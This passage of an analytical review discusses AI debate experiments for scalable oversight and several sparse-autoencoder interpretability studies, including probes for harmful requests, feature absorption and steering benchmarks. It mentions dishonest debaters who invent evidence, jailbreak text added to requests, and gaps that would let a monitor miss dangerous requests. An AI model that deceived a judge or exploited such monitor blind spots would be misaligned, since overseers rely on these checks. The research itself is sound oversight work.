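Khan and colleagues warned that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Many questions people might want to ask an advanced AI system can't be settled by a few lines from a source text.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wide range of tasks, with weaker language models in place of human judges. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had also found. But when the debaters had no hidden information to reveal, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to the survey of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models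 Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore seems to carry over to new tasks better than its advantage over no help. Since the judges were models, the results may not hold for people.

Recent experiments have tested people on real topics, about which they often already have opinions. Michael and colleagues had listed the lack of such a test as a gap in their own study, because their judges knew nothing about the stories and had no strong views to overcome. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. People who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most from debate, improving by 15.2%. This is less encouraging than the average suggests, because people with mistaken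 beliefs have the most to gain from a method that corrects errors.

Carro and colleagues gave judges no source text at all. Their questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For instance, some judges who believed that supersonic airliners had never existed had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or had only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one answer over three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic.

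Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple comparisons). With consultancy, it did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues conclude that, of the two, only debate improves human accuracy.

The evidence for a difference between the two is weaker than that sentence suggests. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the gap in final accuracy could plausibly be anything from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, and its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

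Other parts of the study give debate somewhat more support. Two further groups read a debate before discussing the question with others, and answered before and after reading it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was significant, but the average across all three groups, weighted by size, rose from about 48% to about 59%. Discussion after the debate added little or nothing. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight given to confident judges, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

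Khan and colleagues' worry was partly right. Debate still helped human judges who had no quotations to check, but it raised their accuracy only to around 60%, whereas judges of debates about hidden stories reached 84% to 88%. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the missing quotations. For example, Carro and colleagues held shorter debates and made sure that many judges started out with a false belief.

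Their model judges gave mixed results, as Kenton and colleagues' had. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Human judges started near 50%, which left them much more room to improve, so the contrast doesn't prove that people learn better from debates than models do.

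The best evidence for debate with human judges still comes from questions about short stories, where the story is hidden from the judge and the quotations are guaranteed to be genuine. A proponent who wants to claim more could now test debates on real scientific questions in which debaters have a way to show the judge verified evidence. If Khan and colleagues are right about why their debates worked, the judges' accuracy should rise well above 60%.

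## Checking the objection that the wrong thing was measured

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers have to judge whether a sparse autoencoder has found them by measuring something else that they expect to correlate with success, such as how well its latents classify text. If the score is poor, a proponent can grant that the test was realistic and well run but argue that the score has little to do with the method's purpose.

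This objection may be correct, but a proponent could raise it against almost any score. It became a central point in the argument over SAEs in 2025, after researchers who had hoped SAEs would do well at classification reported that SAEs did not.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published their results in March 2025. They wanted a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs are ever going to help with problems like detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose to detect requests with harmful intent because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there, the results are easy to score, and other people care about the task.

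A probe that reads only a few latents was expected to hold up better on new data than an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary probe can use every entry in the activations, so it may learn accidental regularities in its training data. A probe limited to a few latents is less able to do this. If those latents stood for concepts such as danger and violence, the probe should rely on them and keep working when the data change.

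The team trained probes on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B using 4,046 requests, then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution requests from other sources. Some of the harmful requests included added text meant to trick the model into complying. Other requests contained harmful wording but asked for something innocent, such as a count of the words. The tricks and innocent tasks in the out-of-distribution set did not appear in the training set.

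The chance that a linear probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new requests of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

They also looked for ways the test might have been unfair to SAEs. Their SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot conversations, and training them further on conversations closed about half the gap. They also admitted helping the linear probes. By inspecting latents, they had noticed that only the harmless training requests included questions, and they removed this and other giveaways before training any of the probes.

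The size of the gap is less clear than the summary of the results suggests. In the detailed results, probes on five or more latents largely closed the gap, and the best single latent from the further-trained SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases. But using few latents clearly brought no advantage where the team most expected one.

### Over a hundred more datasets

One task might simply suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and tried them under four difficult conditions:

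- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
- unbalanced data, with 5% to 95% of the examples in one class
- noisy data, with up to half of the training labels flipped
- shifted data, where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language

For scarce and unbalanced data, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation examples, and uses it on new ones. They asked whether this researcher would do better with SAE probes among the options. For noisy and shifted data, where validation examples would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with a standard linear probe. SAE probes gave no overall advantage under any of the four conditions.

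A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" picked out English sentences containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. It was therefore closer to a latent for the two English words than a latent for living rooms.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why a team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. That team had used each latent's highest value in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they switched to the Anthropic method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to give most weight, the SAE probes' share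 of wins fell to 8.7%.

They had a similar experience with mislabelled data. A latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences led them to errors in a well-known grammar dataset. They then found that an ordinary linear probe could be used to find the same errors.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the earlier advantages illusory. That goes slightly too far, because 8.7% is still well above 2.2%, and the single latent classified grammar considerably better than the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences. They also ran their main experiments at the layer where the baselines did best, which may have disadvantaged SAEs on concepts that the model represents more compactly at other layers. Still, a gain that shrinks by more than half when the baseline improves is poor evidence for a method.

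### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

In an exchange on X, Marks disputed what the DeepMind team had tested, but not their numbers. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, had said that the experiments tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. Marks's argument against this has four steps.

1. Imagine an SAE that perfectly splits a model's activations into latents that people can understand, with nothing missing.
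2. A probe restricted to a few of these latents might still generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe.
3. A failure of such probes is therefore compatible with a perfect SAE.
4. What the experiment really tests is whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about interpretability in general and not about SAEs.

The argument depends on its second step, which a hypothetical case makes plausible. Suppose that whether a request counts as harmful depends on 200 separate concepts, from poisons to forged signatures, and that a perfect SAE has a latent for each. A probe on 20 of those latents will miss requests whose harmfulness depends on the other 180 concepts, while a linear probe can use traces of all 200.

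The researchers who ran the tests had conceded much of this. Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. They thought harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or might depend on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that linear probes generalised so well. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed as a limitation that even a model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

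The objection doesn't apply to one measurement in the DeepMind study. The team also trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE, using all the latents at once. If the SAE rebuilt the activations perfectly, these probes would do as well as probes on the originals. They scored 0.048 lower out of distribution with the original SAEs, and 0.039 lower with SAEs trained further on conversations. On new data of the same kind as the training data, they scored only about 0.002 lower. The SAEs had evidently lost information that mattered when the data changed, and general doubts about sparse probes don't explain that. The drop is small, though, and Marks had already counted poor reconstruction among the faults of SAEs in particular.

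### Nanda's answer

Nanda replied that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with SAE probes that performed almost as well as linear probes, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were bad.

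Nanda's answer addresses a different question from the one Marks raised. Knowing that SAEs did worse is enough to decide whether to use them to screen requests, but not to tell whether they find a model's concepts. That requires knowing why they did worse, which Nanda's own "either/or" leaves open. His answer is also weak on the size of the gap, because some of the SAE probes came close.

He made a stronger point when he said that this experiment was not his only reason for changing his mind. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and he shared his team's concerns about missing concepts and niche successes. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

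An example with invented numbers shows how Marks and Nanda could both be right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that SAEs find the right concepts. If they do, they beat linear probes in 30% of tests like this one, and if they don't, in 2%. One failure then lowers that 50% chance only to 42%, as Marks's argument would suggest, but five independent failures lower it to 16%.

The failures are partly related. The DeepMind study and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* share two authors, both relied mainly on the same published collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and both depended on the assumption that a few latents should be enough. If that assumption is wrong, it undermines both results, so they should count as less than two separate failures. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with different SAEs, which rules out a fault peculiar to the Gemma collection. The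 attempts at forgetting add more evidence because they did not involve classification.

Marks accepted that many of Nanda's reasons were good, but he maintained that when SAEs lose to a method unrelated to interpretability, people should think less of interpretability as a whole. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers and don't study the direction they find. Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the DeepMind study, replied that he had lowered his opinion of interpretability more broadly.

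Marks's objection defends SAEs by spreading the blame across his own field, which one would not expect from someone looking for an excuse.

### Who chooses the latents

Marks also said that a fair test would use probes for which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and decides which ones to allow or exclude, as he had done with the classifier that relied on gender. In the DeepMind experiments, a statistical procedure instead picked the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training requests, and nobody checked whether those latents had anything to do with harm.

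The difference matters because a procedure that uses only training data cannot distinguish a relevant feature from a coincidental one. If every harmful request in the training set ends with a full stop, a latent for full stops looks as good as a latent for violence, although a person would reject the full-stop latent at once.

Kantamneni and colleagues had already run a similar test, with language models in place of the person. For three tasks on which SAE probes did poorly on shifted data, they took the eight best latents, had one model describe them, and had another rank them by relevance and mark down any that looked accidental. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop the shift had caused. The living-room latent shows why, since its description was relevant and a careful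 person would probably have kept it.

This is weak evidence against Marks's preferred method. It covers three tasks, and the descriptions came from a model that could be wrong. The DeepMind team had also already removed the most obvious accidents from their data, so a person choosing latents would have had less to do on that data. A full test would leave the accidents in, let people exclude latents without seeing the test data, and give the linear probe help that takes as much human work.

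A reader of the DeepMind post suggested instead measuring how well SAEs predict what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse a request. The model's own notion of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data, and an SAE that faithfully captured the model's notion would score worse against their labels. Predicting behaviour would be closer to the original purpose of SAEs, which was to show what a model is using.

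### The measures that SAE researchers had preferred

Before the probing studies, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how well short descriptions predicted when latents would be active. The objection that the wrong thing was measured is more serious for these two measures than for probing, because a bad SAE can pass them, whereas the concern about probing is that a perfect SAE might fail.

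Smith and colleagues explain how an average interpretability score can mislead. A hypothetical SAE might have 100,000 latents, of which 98,000 each respond to one rare pair of words and score a perfect 1, while the other 2,000 are unreadable and score 0. The average is 0.98. But if one readable latent and 50 unreadable ones are active on a typical token, someone inspecting the model will understand only about one active latent in 51. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to frequently active latents.

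Accurate reconstruction can mislead too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, then trained SAEs with exactly the right number of latents. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A proponent could fairly object that nobody knows whether real models crowd 3,200 concepts into 100 dimensions, as this test did, but the test still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right directions.

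The same researchers then trained SAEs on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, while keeping part of each SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started. In a third, the encoder directions, which determine what a latent responds to, stayed random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
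|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Average interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Accuracy of a single-latent probe | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues' summary, that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs, is too broad. The closest matches mostly come from the version with a nearly fixed decoder, which isn't very random. When a direction has turned 37 degrees, up to 0.6 of its length can come from training. The versions with a fully fixed part did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, and even the one with a fixed decoder had a trained encoder.

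The row for single-latent probes is the most damaging, because a dictionary of random directions did as well as a trained one. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. A single latent that classifies something well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concept. SAE researchers should be as reluctant to cite such successes as Marks was to accept the failures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures and "not a verdict against SAEs".

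### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, so the models had no learned concepts to find. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations, had a language model describe a sample of latents, and scored how well each description picked out the words on which its latent was active.

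In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In a control condition, each word got new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance, so the overlap was not due to the scoring method giving everything a high score.

The control suggests that the high scores come from regularities in the text. Even a random network turns a word into the same numbers at the input each time it appears, and some of that regularity survives in later layers. An SAE can then find a latent for, say, the word "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict the latent's activity very well. The latent is easy to interpret, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

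Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents kept responding to one or a few words.

Two earlier results seemed to contradict those of Heap and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues answered that they also saw a gap in small models, but that it narrowed in larger ones. Their own data support this answer. Another team had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues replied that useful concepts in language tend to be rare, like the word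 "serendipitous", whereas useful concepts in chess need not be. This explanation may be right, but they did not test it.

Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, even though the average scores don't show it. The paper's first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was easier to read as an attack on SAEs. Critics who cite the paper as proof that SAE latents are meaningless go beyond its findings.

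### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

A 2023 dispute over activation patching shows the objection in a more technical form. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one text, save some activations, and copy them into a run on another text. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to "Paris", those activations seem to carry the information about the city. Researchers can also copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction, to locate the information more precisely.

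Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this can succeed for the wrong reason. Two dimensions are enough to make their argument. Suppose the first number in the activations differs between the two texts but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is zero for both texts. The Eiffel Tower text gives (1, 0) and the Colosseum text gives (−1, 0).

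The researcher now copies the value along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. This value is 1/√2 for the first text and −1/√2 for the second, so copying it adds √2 times the direction to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second number, which was 0 in both runs, is now 1. The output changes because the intervention has switched on a pathway that neither text uses, but the researcher concludes that the diagonal carries the information about the city.

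Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be real cases in GPT-2, including one in a sentence-completion task. A typical sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model must complete it with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues did not reject patching. In the same task, they found a direction elsewhere in the model that did seem to carry the information, and they supported this with further experiments on the mechanism.

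In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended the search method that some of them had developed for finding such directions. They objected to both the definition of an illusion and the way Makelov and colleagues had measured it.

The definition depends on a check in which researchers remove the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and patch along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this check to a toy network from the original paper, which has three hidden numbers and simply copies its input. For input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) ought to be a sound direction. Changing the input from 1 to 5 and patching along this direction gives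 the correct output, 5. After the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2) is left, and patching along that gives only 1.8. The direction is therefore illusory according to the check, although Makelov and colleagues call it sound.

The example is less decisive than it looks. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining part to length 1, and they say this makes the apparent illusion larger. In this network, the rescaling makes the illusion vanish, because patching along the rescaled direction gives exactly 5. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues warn about also passes the rescaled check, because a network with a single output has only one direction to patch along. So the toy network cannot show whether the check works in GPT-2, where the layer in question has many outputs.

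Their objection to the measurement is stronger. Makelov and colleagues measured how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Wu and colleagues prefer to count how often the model's answer switches. If the right name leads by 4 points before patching and by 1 afterwards, the first measure shows a 75% effect and the second shows none. In the GPT-2 layers where the illusion was supposed to occur, the answer switched in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues regularly see much higher switch rates, around 85% in one of their own studies, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A gradual measure can still be useful for a layer that contributes only part of an answer, but a direction that almost never changes the answer would probably not have misled researchers who counted switches.

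Both sides expect directions of this kind to be common, and the rest of their disagreement is about what to call them. Wu and colleagues call them facts about how networks represent information, and say that well-supported examples would be interesting rather than worrying. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn how a model can be controlled. But whatever it is called, a pathway that only the experimenter activates does not explain what the model does without intervention.

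### Two questions for the objector

Readers can ask whether the objector would have accepted the measure if the result had been positive, and whether the objector names a better measure.

A "yes" to the question about a positive result is not always a sign of bad faith. In the example with invented numbers, a win over linear probes would have raised the probability that SAEs find the right concepts from 0.5 to 0.94, while a loss lowered it only to 0.42. Passing a hard test can be strong evidence for a method even if failing it would be only weak evidence against it. But a proponent who makes this argument should have said beforehand that failure was likely. The DeepMind team had said the opposite, so they rightly gave the result more weight than Marks, who thought the reasons for expecting a win were weak.

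The question is harder to answer for researchers who promoted SAEs based on reconstruction and average interpretability. They accepted these measures while the scores were good. If they now agree that the measures are weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's concepts, they lose most of their early evidence that SAEs do.

Critics should face the same question. Smith and colleagues wrote that a single success would not have shown that SAEs work in less carefully chosen cases. They were consistent, since they also said their probing results alone were not enough to make them change direction.

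Marks and Wu and colleagues each name a better measure, which they had used in their own work before the dispute. Their objections are therefore worth taking seriously, and critics can test them. If people choose the latents and SAE probes still lose to linear probes that got the same amount of human help, Marks will have no reason to say that the wrong thing was measured.

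## Checking the promise that a better or larger version will work

A proponent who promises a better version concedes that the present one failed. Nobody can test the promised version until it exists, and if it also fails, the proponent can promise another. The promise is worth taking seriously once the proponent names the defect behind the failure, explains why the planned change would remove it, and agrees to judge the new version on the task that the old one failed. Improvement on another measure is a poor substitute, since that measure may have little to do with the failure.

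After probes on SAE latents did badly at spotting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether better training would fix their SAEs. They suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for things that occur mainly in chatbot conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap to linear probes. The team then trained new SAEs only on conversations, reset some latents at random so they could learn something new, and added prompts from the probes' training set. None of these changes made a systematic difference to the probes' performance. The lack of conversations in the original training therefore explains part of the gap, but the rest must have a different cause.

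### What the newer designs change

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Most are meant to reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of latents active at once (L0).

The gated SAE deals with shrinkage, the tendency of the standard SAE to underestimate how active its latents should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace this to an encoder that does two jobs with one number. The number determines whether a latent is active and also how strongly. The sparsity penalty is needed for the first job but distorts the second, so they split the encoder in two:

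f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The part before ⊙ is a gate, which is 1 for latents that are on and 0 for the rest. The part after it gives each latent's strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. In the earlier toy example, the standard SAE produced 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) because a slightly smaller coefficient reduced the penalty. A gated SAE can set the gate to 1 and use the correct coefficient of 5.

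Training can't adjust a gate that jumps from 0 to 1, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the gate's value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore put the penalty on the number that determines whether the gate opens, wherever that number is positive. They also require these numbers to produce a good reconstruction by themselves, which stops the gate from closing on everything.

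As its inventors had predicted, the gated SAE removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction on models with up to 7 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents, which offset the gated version's extra computation. They and their colleagues also rated 342 latents for interpretability without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, and the team concluded only that the two kinds were similarly interpretable. They added that better reconstruction does not necessarily make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

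Other designs avoid shrinkage more simply. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero if it is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.5 becomes 0 and a value of 5 stays 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that their gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder when its two halves share their directions. A TopK SAE keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on activation strength. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

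An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, so it describes what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's layers and predicts that layer's output, also through a small number of latents, so researchers can trace how the layer turns its input into its output. Smith and colleagues didn't expect transcoders to be a breakthrough either, though this was a forecast rather than a test result.

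### Feature absorption

Some defects don't show up as poor reconstruction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes one called feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE should ideally activate both a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent whenever a text is about a pig.

The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using separate mammal and pig latents to represent a text about pigs. Suppose the text's activation is the sum of a mammal direction and a pig direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Separate latents for the two directions would both be active at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same activation at strength √2, or about 1.41. The single latent is sparser by both the number of active latents and their total strength. The SAE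 therefore tends to learn one latent for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs.

The reconstruction is perfect, and "mammals" seems to describe the second latent well, yet that latent never activates for pigs. The gaps can be arbitrary. A latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss the other 5% for no visible reason. This would be a serious flaw in a monitor, because someone watching a latent for dangerous requests would not know which ones it missed.

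Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs do nothing to prevent absorption. All three are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents, and absorption is an efficient way to do that. Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and training each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary might have room for a "mammal" latent but not a "pig" latent, so it has to keep "mammal" active when reconstructing activations from text about a pig.

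### What the new designs improved

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs clearly reduced absorption. With 40 to 200 latents active at a time, they did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs.

Matryoshka-style SAEs also did well on a test modelled on the use that Marks had defended. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers delete the 20 or so latents most closely tied to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at predicting professions. These SAEs beat the other designs by 30–40% on some measures, most clearly on this test and on absorption. This is the best-kept promise in the SAE literature, because the inventors named a defect, had a reason to expect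 their change to help, and saw gains on measures other than reconstruction.

The advantage in removing gender did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographic groups less well. The advantage also often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active. Simpler methods still beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

Improvements in reconstruction did not lead to better classification. The original ReLU design was the worst at reconstruction, but large ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents were the best at classifying text with a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues compared all eight designs on their 113 datasets and found a slight improvement with release date that was not statistically significant.

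Eight designs are too few to reveal a small trend, and Kantamneni and colleagues saw hints of improvement under their more difficult conditions, so critics can't treat this result as proof that the designs made no difference. But a proponent who promised that better reconstruction would make SAEs competitive with ordinary probes needed a large effect, and Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find one.

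### More latents

An obvious way to improve an SAE is to give it a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to describe. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also became worse at removing gender from the classifier, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

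The pattern held when the researchers deleted more than 20 latents, so this doesn't seem to be only because deleting 20 matters less in a larger dictionary. The researchers think larger dictionaries split concepts into finer pieces. But they trained all the SAEs on the same amount of data, so the larger ones might have done better with more.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe an extreme case that shows why size alone isn't enough. An SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using only one latent at a time, if it had a separate latent for each possible activation. Such an SAE would be a lookup table and would explain nothing about the model.

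Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of up to a million latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that the number of latents was relatively unimportant for probing too.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. When they increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in its answers. This was good evidence against the worry that SAEs would find recognisable concepts only in toy models. But one example could not show how many other latents would work as well, or whether a simpler method would have had the same effect.

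### Steering and the AxBench dispute

Steering a model with an SAE means turning a latent up or down to change the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its answer. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

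The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the final score zero. An answer with 2 points for the concept and 2 for fluency still gets 0 overall if it gets 0 for the instruction. This rule is sensible because pushing a latent hard enough will make almost any model repeat the concept and ignore the question.

Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, averaged 0.894, while SAEs averaged 0.165. Difference-in-means, a very simple method, scored 0.239. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then steers along the result. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction from labelled examples and scored 0.543. Steering along the direction of a linear probe is also simple, but it scored only 0.098, lower than SAEs.

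The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the SAEs' own latents. This helped the SAEs by guaranteeing a latent for every concept, but hurt them wherever a description was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor descriptions explained at least part of the low scores. They tried using labelled examples instead to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but their steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, so the latent that best detects a concept is evidently not the best one for making a model talk about it.

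Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, based their reply on the difference between latents that mainly detect patterns in a model's input and latents that mainly influence its output. One latent in an early layer responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up does little until the model collapses into repeating "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". Another latent, near the end of the model, favours the word "hair". Turning it up produces the fluent phrase "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

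Arad and colleagues find the useful latents with an output score. They list the 20 words that a latent's direction favours most, give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up sharply and measure how likely the model is to produce one of those words. This takes one run per latent and no labels, so SAEs keep their main advantage over trained methods. They discarded latents with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, using Gemma 2 9B. For the other methods, they used the scores that Wu and colleagues had published.

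| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAEs, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAEs, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

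Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the AxBench result. This is a good reply to a negative result because they named a defect, gave a reason for it and retested on the benchmark that SAEs had failed.

The table supports Arad and colleagues' claim less strongly than their summary suggests. Their SAEs scored higher than those of Wu and colleagues even before they discarded any latents. At layer 31, this higher starting score accounts for three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. Choosing latents by output score improved their starting score by 86% at layer 20 but by only 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their higher starting score may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. If so, the other methods might also have scored higher in a rerun, and comparing the new SAE figures with the old figures for ReFT-r1 isn't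 quite fair.

They also say that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure compares SAEs with LoRA, but SAEs reached 87% of ReFT-r1's higher score.

The selected scores also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, while the other methods had to steer towards all 500. In a separate sample of latents from every layer, a cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60%. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept can't substitute another whose latent works better. A fair comparison would score every method only on the concepts that passed, and report how many did.

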